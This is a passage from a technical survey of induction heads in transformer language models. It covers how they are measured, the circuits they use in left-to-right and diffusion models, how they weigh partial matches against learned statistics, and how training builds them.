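Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the ratio is 1, the maximum. Yet the first column shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. This can happen because the eigenvectors, $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 3)$, are far from orthogonal. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the tokens' effects on their own logits, so a positive sum means only that the matrix copies on average.

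Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this failure and consider other measures, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other logit. None of these measures settles what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, some heads carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is a kind of copying even though no single token is copied.

Evidence that does not depend on eigenvalues also supports the mechanism. In the same two-layer models, Scherlis replaced the attention scores of individual heads with idealised ones and measured how much of the loss increase from ablating each head this reversed. Olsson and colleagues published the results alongside their paper. For the previous-token head, attending only to the preceding token reversed 99% of the increase. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and the start token reversed about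 65%. Also allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points, which leaves about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

### Same behaviour, different circuit

The two definitions select the same heads in small attention-only models, where the behavioural scores correlate well with the eigenvalue measures, but they can select different heads in other models.

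Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 has induction heads that work without a previous-token head. In the text "s a b c a", the earlier head attends from position 5 back to position 2, where a last occurred, and copies that position's vector into the stream at position 5. The induction head then looks for the position after it. In the notation above, its memory is

$$W^2_{QK} = \sum_t p'_t\, p_{t+1}^\top$$

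where $p'_t$ is the relabelled position vector. The head attends to position 3 and copies b, just as before. This is Q-composition. On repeated random tokens the head could score as well as any other induction head, but a search for K-composition with a previous-token head would miss it. The trick requires position vectors in the residual stream, so it is not available to models with rotary embeddings.

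A change to the architecture can make the earlier head unnecessary. Olsson and colleagues trained models in which each key is a mixture of the current position's key and the previous one:

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is a trained number for each head and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. One-layer models with this change showed the sudden improvement on late tokens that otherwise appears only in deeper models. This is good evidence that the missing ingredient in a single layer is a key that depends on the preceding token, and not depth as such.

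The matching half of the circuit can also occur without the copying half. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads attend to the token that followed the current one last time but do not promote it. They are not induction heads under either definition, though a study that used only the prefix-matching score would count them as induction heads. The paper does not explain their purpose.

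### Induction in both directions

The circuit described so far belongs to models that process text from left to right. Masked diffusion language models start from a text with many blanks and fill them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only models of both kinds with the same architecture and data. They tested the models on 256 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much higher the log probability of the correct token was than in a control text without the repeat.

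With two layers, the diffusion models gained 4.13 when the intact copy came before the blank and 4.07 when it came after. A gain of 4.13 makes the correct token about 60 times as probable. With one layer, the gain was near zero for both kinds of model.

The circuit has to change to fill in a blank. In a left-to-right model, the current token is visible and its embedding serves as the query. Every blank has the same embedding, so the query has to come from the neighbours. Suppose the text contains "a b c" in one place and "a _ c" in another. A previous-token head writes the label for a at both b and the blank, and a next-token head writes a label for c at both. Induction heads in the next layer match the labels at the blank to those at b, whichever copy comes first. The QK memory for the left neighbour becomes $\sum_a e'_a e_a'^{\,\top}$, with relabelled vectors on both sides, so the circuit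 uses Q-composition and K-composition together.

Catruna and Radoi confirmed this by splitting the induction heads' attention scores into contributions from earlier components. The term in which the same neighbour head supplies both query and key added 2.7 to 8.3 to the score, while every other term stayed below 2.4. Ablation results are consistent with this. In six models with total scores between 3.5 and 4.9, removing the main previous-token head lowered the total by 2.1 to 3.3, and removing the main next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3.

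The researchers also tested cases where the two neighbours supported different answers. One passage matched the blank only on its left and suggested one answer, and another matched only on its right and suggested the other. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Ablating the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer that the right neighbour supported, and ablating the next-token head shifted it towards the other.

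The diffusion models' only advantage is that they can use tokens on both sides of the blank. When the four neighbours on the left were visible and the four on the right were hidden, the two-layer diffusion model scored 2.23, against 3.46 for the left-to-right model. The diffusion model scored 4.39 when both sides were visible. No single head copies perfectly. In the head that Catruna and Radoi examined most closely, the attended token got the highest logit for only about one token in five.

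The analysis of weights and ablations used versions of the models with normalisation replaced by a fixed scaling, which kept the circuit but changed the scores somewhat. The result also comes from random tokens and models with at most three layers and no multilayer perceptrons, so it does not show that large diffusion models use the same circuit on ordinary text.

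## Partial matches and conflicts with learned statistics

In the worked example of the induction head, the current token had occurred only once before, and the learned weights favoured no other continuation. In ordinary text, however, a common word may have occurred thirty times with a dozen different successors, an earlier passage may match the last few words only in part, and training may have made the copied token very unlikely.

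### A weighted count of earlier contexts

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, work out what the circuit computes when it compares several tokens of context instead of one. In their construction, the first layer has one head for each token of context. One head copies the token one place back, another copies the token two places back, and each writes under its own label. A single head in the second layer then compares the end of the text with the tokens before every earlier position. With two tokens of context, and in the notation used above for the basic circuit, its memory is

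$$W^2_{QK} = \beta_1 \sum_a e_a\, e_a'^{\,\top} + \beta_2 \sum_a e'_a\, e_a''^{\,\top}$$

Here $e'_a$ labels a position with the token $a$ one place back, and $e''_a$ labels a position with $a$ two places back. The first sum compares the current token with the token before the attended position, as in an ordinary induction head. The second sum makes the same comparison one place further back. The score adds the two results, so the softmax multiplies their effects. A position gets a weight of $e^{\beta_1+\beta_2}$ if both tokens match, $e^{\beta_1}$ if only the more recent one does, $e^{\beta_2}$ if only the older one does, and 1 if neither does.

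Each position then adds its weight $w_s$ to the token $x_s$ that stands there, which is the token that followed the context in question. The predicted probability of token $m$ is

$$P(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/V + \sum_s w_s\, \mathbb{1}\{x_s = m\}}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_s w_s}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\kappa$ is the score of a start-of-text token. Without such a token, both terms with $\kappa$ disappear.

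Suppose a text ends in "Doctor Lee". Earlier in the text, "smiled" followed "Doctor Lee" once, and "frowned" followed "Lee" four times, each time with a word other than "Doctor" before "Lee". Another 50 positions match neither word, and there is no start token.

| Earlier context | Next word | Weight with β₁ = 2, β₂ = 1 | Weight with β₁ = 4, β₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctor Lee", once | smiled | e³ ≈ 20 | e⁶ ≈ 403 |
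| "Lee" alone, four times | frowned | 4e² ≈ 30 | 4e⁴ ≈ 218 |
| Neither word, 50 times | various | 50 | 50 |

With the smaller weights, "frowned" gets a probability of 30% and "smiled" 20%. Doubling the weights reverses the order, giving "smiled" 60% and "frowned" 33%. One full match outweighs $n$ matches of the recent token alone whenever $e^{\beta_2} > n$, so it outweighs up to two of them if $\beta_2 = 1$ and up to seven if $\beta_2 = 2$. The weight on the recent token cancels out because both kinds of match include it.

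The start token gets the same score whatever the context, and in the construction its value vector spreads its weight evenly over the vocabulary. It therefore works like a few imaginary observations of every token, known as pseudo-counts. If the vocabulary has five tokens and a context has occurred three times, always before b, a plain count gives b a probability of 100%. Adding one pseudo-count per token lowers that probability to 4/8, or 50%, and gives each of the other four tokens 12.5%. The circuit reproduces this rule exactly in the limit of large $\beta$, provided $\kappa$ grows correspondingly.

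Older language models, which counted word sequences, faced the same difficulty: long contexts predict well but rarely recur. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing mixes the predictions from long and short contexts in fixed proportions. Katz back-off uses the longest context that has occurred and falls back on a shorter one only if there is none. The induction circuit combines features of both. If every $\beta$ is equal, a position with $j$ matching tokens has the weight

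$$e^{\beta j} = (1+\gamma)^j, \qquad \gamma = e^{\beta} - 1$$

Expanding the power gives one term for every subset of the matching tokens, so the total is a mixture of counts for longer and shorter contexts, in proportions that depend on the text. If the full context has never occurred, its term is zero and the total comes from the shorter contexts. Unlike the two classical methods, the circuit also counts matches with a gap, where the older token is the same but the recent one differs.

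### Partial matches in trained models

To test whether training produces this estimator, D'Angelo and colleagues generated random sequences over five tokens in which the next token depends on the previous two. The rule differs for each sequence, so a model has to infer it from the sequence itself. In one version of the task, the contexts are unrelated. In the other, contexts that share their most recent token tend to have similar continuations, which makes partial matches informative.

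On the first version, the trained models came close to the best possible predictions, while a circuit that used only exact matches and had no start token did much worse on short sequences. On the second, a hand-built circuit in which only $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were trained predicted about as well as fully trained transformers, and all of them did better than every fixed pseudo-count. A standard two-layer transformer with multilayer perceptrons showed the same attention patterns as the construction. It had first-layer heads that copy from one and two places back, and a second-layer head that attends to both full and partial matches. Where the learned weights can be read, the recent token has the larger one, which suits the second version of the task.

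The agreement looks close, but the paper shows it through curves and attention maps and does not give a number for the fit. In the detailed example without a start token, the first layer was also already a set of copying heads when training began, so the example is weak evidence that training finds this layer on its own.

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) ran Mistral-7B, a model with 1,024 heads, on passages from four novels and measured how much attention the heads gave to tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the latest words. Relative to the average for tokens at the same distance, attention was 1.71 times as high after a one-token match, 3.80 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after a match of three or more. Some heads reacted far more strongly, including one in layer 18 with ratios of 21, 176 and 147 for the same match lengths.

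Oskin reads this as the same exponential rule that D'Angelo and colleagues found, but the fit is loose. The second matching token multiplies the pooled attention by 2.2, while further tokens multiply it by only 1.2. The estimator allows this if tokens further back have small weights. Oskin also did not ablate any heads, so the measurement shows where the heads attend but not how the model uses the result.

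### How much of an induction head the simple description explains

Causal scrubbing tests a description of a circuit by replacing everything the description treats as irrelevant with values from an unrelated text. If the description is complete, the model should predict as well as before.

Researchers applied this test to two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They used web text and looked only at predictions after tokens where induction tends to improve on learned word-pair statistics. Feeding the two heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. They then measured how much of this 0.053 difference each description recovered.

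The simple description makes three claims: the query depends only on the current token's embedding, the key only on what the previous-token head copied, and the value only on the attended token's embedding. Tested separately, these claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the difference, but together they recovered 35%. Each row of the table below adds to or refines the one before it.

| Description | Share recovered |
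|---|---|
| Simple match-and-copy | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, with attention weights from the unrelated text | 62% |
| Queries and keys also draw on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Three heads that attend to repeats of the current token count as attending to the token itself | 86% |
| The previous-token head has exceptions, for example after "a" or "an" | 89% |

The first addition is the largest, but it changes the match-and-copy account very little. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and write a transformed copy of its embedding into the residual stream. The induction head's query reads these copies as well as the original embedding, so removing them damages the match even though it still concerns the same token. The next addition changes what the head matches by giving it access to three tokens instead of one. This adds 14 percentage points, which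 is consistent with longer matches having more influence.

The low figure of 35% is therefore mainly evidence against the claim that only one previous-token head and the raw embeddings matter. It does not show how large models behave, because this model has only two layers and no multilayer perceptrons.

### Choosing between several earlier occurrences

When a phrase has occurred many times, induction heads in the same model can attend to different occurrences. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) repeated a line from *Richard III* seven times and looked at induction heads in one layer of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, one preferred the first, and another spread its attention over all of them. When the researchers scrambled the words of the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to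 it.

In a follow-up study, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested this with random tokens. They built sequences from short blocks that contain the same tokens in different orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", and repeated the blocks in shuffled order. The token after c is a in the second block but b in the third, so a head that attends equally to every successor of c cannot predict which comes next. The model has to use second-order context, meaning the tokens before c.

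All the models tested learned to predict these sequences from the prompt alone. Each had some "adaptive" induction heads, in later layers, that learned to attend to the successor from the right kind of block, while other induction heads, in earlier layers, did not. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller Qwen models to chance performance and severely impaired the 3-billion-parameter one, whereas zeroing the same number of other heads did little harm.

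The adaptive heads depend on earlier heads for their information about the block. Saanum and colleagues ablated one of these earlier heads, a layer-13 head that attends one place back. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for those from the right block. They conclude that the ablated head supplies more than the preceding token. It can do this because, by layer 13, the vector one place back already contains information that earlier heads fetched from further back. A chain of previous-token heads can thus carry a longer context forward, whereas D'Angelo and colleagues' construction uses several heads in parallel. The ablation does not show where the basic one-token label comes from once this head is removed, though another previous-token head may supply it.

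Matching the last few tokens cannot always explain where a head attends. One of the study's natural-language prompts mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then says that seeing the Alamo made the writer like "San". The clue, "Alamo", is several words before the final "San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early induction head attended to both about equally. The adaptive head showed the same preference across 32 such prompts, but the researchers tested only attention on them and did not ablate the heads.

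Oskin found something similar in Mistral-7B. Sixteen heads that copy from distant text chose the same earlier occurrence as a longest-match rule only about half the time. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads supplied a prediction, they were right and the rule was wrong. In roughly four fifths of those cases, the chosen occurrence shared no preceding token with the current text, but it usually came from the same scene or concerned the same person. Low overlap is more likely in cases where the rule fails, so these figures do not show how often the heads choose occurrences without an exact match in general. The later section on in-context learning considers whether some heads match by meaning instead of by token.

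### When the prompt contradicts training

The copied token also has to compete with the learned word-pair statistics, which the feed-forward layer adds to the logits in the circuit of Bietti and colleagues. Wang and Sato derive the resulting logit. If the current token is $q$ and attention is sharp, the logit of token $v$ is approximately

$$\log \pi(v \mid q) + \tau\, \frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')}$$

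where $\pi(v \mid q)$ is the learned probability of $v$ after $q$, $f(v)$ is the number of times $v$ has followed $q$ in the prompt, and $\tau$ is the strength of the induction head's output memory.

Suppose a model has learned that "Francisco" follows "San" with probability 0.5 and "Antonio" with probability 0.05. If the prompt mentions only San Antonio, copying makes "Antonio" more likely than "Francisco" when the copying strength $\tau$ exceeds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. If the prompt mentions San Antonio three times and San Francisco once, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and $\tau$ has to exceed 4.6. At $\tau = 1$, copying can overcome a learned preference of at most 2.7 to 1.

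This formula depends only on the shares, so a single occurrence has as much influence as a hundred that agree. A start token that takes a fixed amount of attention would change this, because one match would then receive a smaller part of the total than a hundred would. The formula also needs a minimum value for $\pi$. Without one, a pair that never occurred in training would have a logit of minus infinity, and no amount of copying could produce it.

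Wang and Sato tested the prediction on a two-layer transformer trained on pairs of capitals and countries. They gave it prompts in which one word appeared with two partners, neither of which the model had learned. As one partner became more frequent, the model predicted it more often, and the preference switched when the two were about equally frequent. Sometimes the model ignored both and gave a word it had learned in training. This happened more often when the partners were equally frequent, as the formula implies, since each then gets only half of the boost. But it also happened more often when one partner almost completely dominated, contrary to the formula.

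In Bietti and colleagues' experiments with random triggers, the model often predicted the copied character when the learned statistics made it unlikely. This behavior makes sense for their data, where a surprising pair is a sign that the sequence has its own rule for what follows the pair's first character.

### Position encoding and missed patterns

Copying can compete with learned statistics only if the previous-token head has labelled the right position. In the circuit with absolute positions, this head stores a separate pair $p_t p_{t-1}^\top$ for every position $t$. Wang and Sato point out that in a simplified account of training, with one gradient step per matrix, the strength of this pair falls roughly as $1/t$. The head therefore learns to attend to the previous position near the start of a text but may fail to do so later on.

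With relative position encoding, the memory links each token to a vector that means "one place back", and the same entry works anywhere in the text. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, the model with relative encoding had stored over 90% of the intended pairs. The model with absolute encoding lacked most of the pairs for the second half of the sequence. In another test, the models were trained on sequences of 128 tokens and tested on sequences of 256. On the longer sequences, the absolute model's accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, while the relative model's rose from 87% to 90%.

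In the relative version, entries belong to tokens, so a token that never appeared in training has no entry and the head fails to look back from it. The absolute version still works in that case. Both results are for a simplified encoding that adds a position vector to the key, which differs from the rotary embeddings that most current models use.

### Separating copied tokens from learned ones

If attention copies tokens from the prompt and the feed-forward layers hold the learned statistics, removing a feed-forward layer should make a model follow the prompt more closely. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) tested this with a synthetic task in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*. In each sequence, a trigger character is followed half the time by a target character specific to that sequence and half the time by a generic character that is the same in every sequence. A trained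 two-layer transformer gave the generic character a probability of about 0.5, matching its frequency after the trigger. After the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98. The second-layer attention head had learned to attend to earlier targets and skip the generic characters.

This split requires both attention and feed-forward layers. In a model without feed-forward layers, the attention head's value matrix also stored the generic character, along a single direction.

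Chen and colleagues also give an example from Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. After "Madrid is located in", the full model gives "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. Replacing feed-forward weights with a low-rank approximation lowers "the" to 0.027 and raises "Spain" to 0.300. The example shows that those weights favour a generic continuation. The model has to get "Spain" from its weights because the word does not appear in the prompt, so this is not a case of copying.

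In larger models, the conflict involves more components than one copying head and one store of statistics. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a model can lose information from the prompt because copying heads fail to retain it or because feed-forward layers overwrite it with stored knowledge. Other heads can also suppress copying. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) re-examined heads that earlier work had linked to the choice between a true answer and a false one stated in the prompt. It found that these heads suppress copying in general, since they also lowered the true answer's score when the prompt stated that answer.

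Heads that favour the prompt and heads that favour stored knowledge may not have fixed roles. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites experiments in which they switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge. Strengthening or weakening a single head is therefore an unreliable way to make a model favour its prompt.

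## How training builds the circuit

An induction circuit copies correctly only when its previous-token, matching and output memories are all in place. But gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change lowers the loss right away while the other weights stay fixed. Bietti and colleagues explain how the circuit can still form, from the top layer down. The output memory lowers the loss slightly even before the heads attend to particular tokens. Once it has formed, the second layer's matching memory receives a gradient, and once the matching memory has formed, the previous-token head receives one too.

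### Learning from an average

Attention scores start close to zero, so the softmax weights every position about equally and the second-layer head returns an average over the whole text. In Bietti and colleagues' task, the model has to predict a trigger's partner, which has already appeared in the sequence. Over many sequences, the average therefore contains slightly more of a token when that token is the answer, which is enough for training to link the token to its own logit.

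A lemma on noisy inputs makes this precise. If $x$ is the input to a matrix $W$, $y$ is the correct token and the unembedding vectors stay fixed, the gradient is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_k p(y=k)\; w_U(k)\,(\hat{\mu}_k - \mu_k)^\top$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average input when $k$ is the right answer, and $\hat{\mu}_k$ is the average input weighted by the model's probability for $k$ divided by $k$'s true frequency. Gradient descent adds $\mu_k$ to the key stored for $k$ and subtracts $\hat{\mu}_k$, so whatever the two averages share cancels out.

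Suppose the input is $e_y + p_t$, a token to be copied plus a random position, with $V$ equally likely tokens and $W = 0$ initially. The average position vector is the same for every correct token, so it cancels in the gradient. After one step of size $\eta$, the correct token has a logit of $\frac{\eta}{V}(1 - \frac{1}{V})$ and every other token has $-\frac{\eta}{V^2}$, regardless of position.

The same argument applies to the output of attention averaged over $T$ positions. When the answer is $k$, the average contains one guaranteed copy of $k$ with weight $1/T$, and the rest looks like any other text. In simulations, a few batches of 8,192 characters each were enough to pick out this signal, and wider models needed less data. The model still predicts badly because every character in the text gets a similar boost. The step also stores some unwanted pairs that link a token's relabelled copy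 to the token's logit. Bietti and colleagues expect these to fade once attention is focused.

### From the output back to the first layer

Once the output memory is in place, attending to the partner raises the correct logit, so training can improve the second layer's QK matrix by increasing attention to the partner. This requires a feature that distinguishes the partner's position, and the untrained first layer happens to supply a weak one.

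Suppose the trigger q is at position 127, its partner is at 128, and q appears again at 256. The first-layer head averages over all the positions it can read, so the label $e'_q$ has a weight of $1/128$, or 0.0078, at position 128. Its average weight over all 256 positions is about 0.0028, because the head can't read q before position 127. The gradient therefore strengthens the link between the query $e_q$ and the label $e'_q$. Other tokens have no systematic advantage at the partner's position.

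This link alone does not solve the task. Every position from 127 on contains some of the label, so the second layer spreads its attention over half the text, and the model is likely to predict the trigger itself. The loss falls if the label becomes stronger specifically at position 128, which happens when position 128 attends to position 127. This produces a gradient for the first layer's QK matrix, and over many texts the matrix stores a pair for each position and the one before it.

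### Recall probes and frozen layers

To test this order, Bietti and colleagues tracked all three memories throughout training with their memory recall probe, which counts how many of the intended pairs a matrix returns correctly. They removed the feed-forward layer, trained only on the predictable partners, and froze some of the matrices for the first 300 steps.

The output memory learned the right pairs even with both QK matrices frozen at their random initial values, but the QK matrices learned nothing while the output memory was frozen. The order was less strict between the two attention layers. The second layer's QK matrix was easier to learn with the first layer's frozen than the reverse, but training both together seemed to help.

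The first layer stored the pairs for the first 64 positions much faster than those for later positions. A trigger usually first appears early in the text, so the previous-token head only needs to work there.

When the researchers restored the feed-forward layer and trained on every character, the model learned the general letter-pair frequencies first. The output memory also improved early, but accuracy on the partners rose only later, as the QK matrices improved. Late in training, probe scores for the output memory and the feed-forward layer fell slightly. The feed-forward layer also receives the induction head's output and may start to use it, in which case neither matrix would hold exactly the pairs the construction assigns to it.

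### Three gradient steps, and all parts at once

Bietti and colleagues also prove that three gradient steps can build the circuit: first on the output memory, then on the second layer's QK matrix, and then on the first layer's. The proof relies on a heavily simplified setup in which each text has one trigger, all characters are equally likely, and the loss is computed only at the trigger's second occurrence. The matrices start at zero, the gradients are exact averages over unlimited data, and the embeddings are wide enough to be nearly orthogonal. In the second step, the keys contain only the first layer's output, and the queries and values contain only the original embeddings. The third step replaces the second layer's softmax with a linear approximation.

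The proof also requires the text length $T$ to be small relative to the vocabulary size $V$. In the second step, the wanted link has a strength of order $1/T$ and the bound on the unwanted links is of order $T/V$, so $V$ must be much larger than $T^2$. The experiments use 65 characters and 256 positions, so the theorem explains the mechanism but does not cover the models in the experiments. The paper notes that a finer analysis could loosen the bound.

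A larger limitation is that the theorem's training procedure imposes the order by training one matrix at a time. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives the order with all the parts training together. The model reads $n$ pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items, and has to return that item's label. If training starts from zero and the data favour no direction, 19 numbers describe all the weights throughout training. Only three grow large, which are the strengths of the three parts of the induction circuit. Training only those three gave almost the same curves.

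For these three strengths, the paper proves that the output emerges first, then the second layer's matching, then the first layer's step back from label to item. The output takes time proportional to $n$, and the other two take time proportional to $n^2$. An untrained head returns an average in which the right label has a weight of about $1/n$, so the gradient on the output is also about $1/n$. The second layer has to match on an item that the first layer also delivers at a strength of about $1/n$, so the second layer's gradient is about $1/n^2$. Once the output and the matching are in place, the first layer has a strong gradient and learns its step quickly. Doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the full circuit take about four times as long to form. Experiments also show this quadratic growth.

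The proof assumes exactly orthogonal inputs and a question that always concerns the last pair. A follow-up, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to tasks such as matching several tokens or chaining several lookups. It proves that a model that starts within a certain small family of weight settings stays in it. Experiments suggest, but do not prove, that models with other starting points end up there too. Where several circuits could solve a task, the random starting weights determined which one formed, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. This may be one reason heads with the same behaviour can depend on different circuits.

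### Why the improvement is sudden

Small models often stay at a mediocre loss for a long time and then improve abruptly as induction heads form. Language models go through a similar change. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) traced the abrupt improvement to how the parts of the circuit depend on one another. They trained two-layer attention-only models on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence shows two characters with randomly assigned labels, then another image of one of those characters, which the model has to label.

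The models first plateaued at 50% accuracy, where they gave equal probability to the two labels in the sequence and ignored the other three. A trained output memory with unfocused attention would produce exactly this pattern, although first-layer heads also contributed directly to the prediction at this stage. Accuracy then rose to 99.99% as the induction heads appeared.

To find out which parts cause the delay, the researchers used a method they call clamping. They replaced one part of the computation with its ideal result from the first training step and trained the rest as usual. They kept only one second-layer head for these runs.

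| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
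| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact: one copies the previous token in the first layer, one does the matching in the second layer, and one copies the label to the output. Each develops smoothly if the other two already work. Earlier explanations focused on the first two and treated the final copying as easy.

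A toy model shows why training can plateau when the output is a product of several parts. Suppose the output is $abc$, the target is 1 and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate $bc\,(1-abc)$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are 1 instead, it is 0.9, so $a$ grows about 90 times as fast. As the numbers grow, each speeds up the others, and the loss falls suddenly.

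In the toy model, parameters that start at zero stay there. A transformer avoids this because attention scores of zero still give every position a share of the attention, so the output memory has a gradient from the start. The top-down order is therefore compatible with the sudden improvement, because the output memory starts to form early but the loss falls sharply only when attention can select the right token.

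Extra heads speed up learning. With all eight second-layer heads available, all of them developed some induction behaviour, and ablating any one of them at the end of training reduced accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. Each head could also learn the task alone, but more slowly than the full set.

### What the training data change

Bietti and colleagues found that induction develops more slowly when sequences contain fewer triggers, or when the triggers are rare characters or are chosen at random for each sequence. The recall probes suggest that few or rare triggers delay the output memory because they leave fewer partners to learn from. Random triggers seem to delay the QK matrices instead, because the second layer has to store a pair for every possible trigger.

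Singh and colleagues used clamping to separate such effects more cleanly. Increasing the number of character classes slowed matching but not copying, while increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the sudden improvement.

The choice of partners during training affects what the model can copy later. When Bietti and colleagues drew partners from the ordinary letter-pair frequencies, the trained model was less accurate on unusual partners. Models trained on uniformly random partners did well on both ordinary and unusual partners. The feed-forward layer can already predict an ordinary partner, so these examples leave little error for the induction head to correct.

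For language models, the question is which of the many documents in the training set promote induction heads. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen and colleagues estimate this with influence functions, which predict how a measurement would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an example $z$ and a head with parameters $\theta$, the influence is

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f$$

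where $L(z)$ is the loss on the example, $f$ measures how well the head does its job, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which the method approximates. A positive value means that training on $z$ should strengthen the head.

The highest-ranked examples were full of repetition: XML and LaTeX markup, program code, database rows, and strings of the same few letters. The researchers then retrained four small Pythia models with the original data order and random seeds. Deleting up to 10% of the examples, chosen by influence, delayed the formation of induction heads, and duplicating them sped it up. Deleting or duplicating random examples had almost no effect.

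Repetitive text had more effect on when the heads formed than on whether they formed. The altered models eventually reached similar scores, and the heads kept strengthening even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the critical period. Useful examples were spread evenly over training, so no special batch set off the change. These results fit the small-scale theory, in which any text with repeated pairs supplies some gradient.

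Chen and colleagues also had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 examples for the smallest Pythia model and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10–16% at the end of the training interval in all four models. Since the earlier interventions changed only the timing, these gains probably reflect the circuit forming sooner. In the largest of the four, patterns from its own data raised the score by only 2.6%, less than patterns from the smallest model did. The researchers retrained models only up to 160 million parameters. For models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they ranked examples but did not test them.

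### A separate module for copying

If induction heads form because copying lowers the loss, a model that can copy by other means should develop fewer of them. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, provide such a case. They add a module after the last layer that scores every earlier position against the current one and turns the scores into weights $\alpha(s)$ with a softmax. The model mixes the result with its ordinary prediction $p_{\text{LM}}$:

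$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda \sum_{s:\,x_s = v} \alpha(s)$$

where $x_s$ is the token at position $s$ and the model computes $\lambda$ afresh at each step. The training objective is still only to predict the next token.

The researchers tested models of 1.7 billion parameters on 64 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and counted the heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.3. The ordinary models had 13 to 15 such heads, while the models with the module had 4. The models with the module also copied better, as long as some of their layers could attend to the whole text. On 1,024 random tokens followed by a repeat, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8, worse than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly, while its counterpart with the module copied almost perfectly.

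The module takes its queries and keys from the last layer, so copying still depends on earlier layers to supply the information that identifies the right position. The head count depends on the threshold of 0.3, and a head below it may still contribute to copying.

Godey and Artzi attribute most of the copying module's benefit to its effect on training rather than to what the finished module can express. An ordinary model computes an error for every token in the vocabulary, then passes it back through a vector with far fewer entries. In a 135-million-parameter model, this step lost over 99% of the gradient's size. The copying module has one score per earlier position instead of one per vocabulary token, and it preserved up to 85% early in the text. When the researchers stopped the module's gradients from reaching the earlier layers, most of the improvement disappeared.

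### From frozen embeddings to full training

Bietti and colleagues repeated their experiment with trained embeddings, normalisation and a nonlinear feed-forward layer. The loss, accuracy and recall probes developed much as before, even though the keys and values now changed during training. With four heads per layer, one first-layer head did most of the attending to previous tokens, while the second-layer heads shared the induction. The main findings therefore do not depend on frozen random embeddings, at least in a two-layer model with a 65-character vocabulary.

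A frozen random OV matrix supplies the labels without training, whereas a full model may have to learn them. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, supplying perfect attention to the previous token barely changed the loss curve. The curve changed considerably when they also supplied the copied information, kept apart from the token's own embedding.

Vocabulary size may matter even more. The small models have 65 characters and 128 dimensions, so the errors for all characters fit into their internal vectors and the models learn the output memory quickly. Language models usually have tens of thousands of tokens and far fewer dimensions. Godey and Artzi trained 135-million-parameter models on sequences that repeat a single symbol, and with 512,000 possible symbols the ordinary model reached only 34% accuracy. The copying module solved the task at every vocabulary size, but it brought no improvement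 in models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 is smaller than their width. Learning the output memory, the first and easiest step in the small models, could therefore be slow in a language model.

The evidence for the order of learning comes from small models on synthetic tasks. Chen and colleagues tracked previous-token heads and induction heads in language models, but their scores measure where a head attends, so they cannot show whether the output memory formed first.

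## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning

Early in training, language models abruptly get better at using their context, and their induction heads form at the same time. Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Later experiments support this for verbatim copying and for much of the improvement in predicting tokens late in a text, but not for learning a task from a few examples, which in larger models depends mainly on other heads.

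### The 2022 hypothesis

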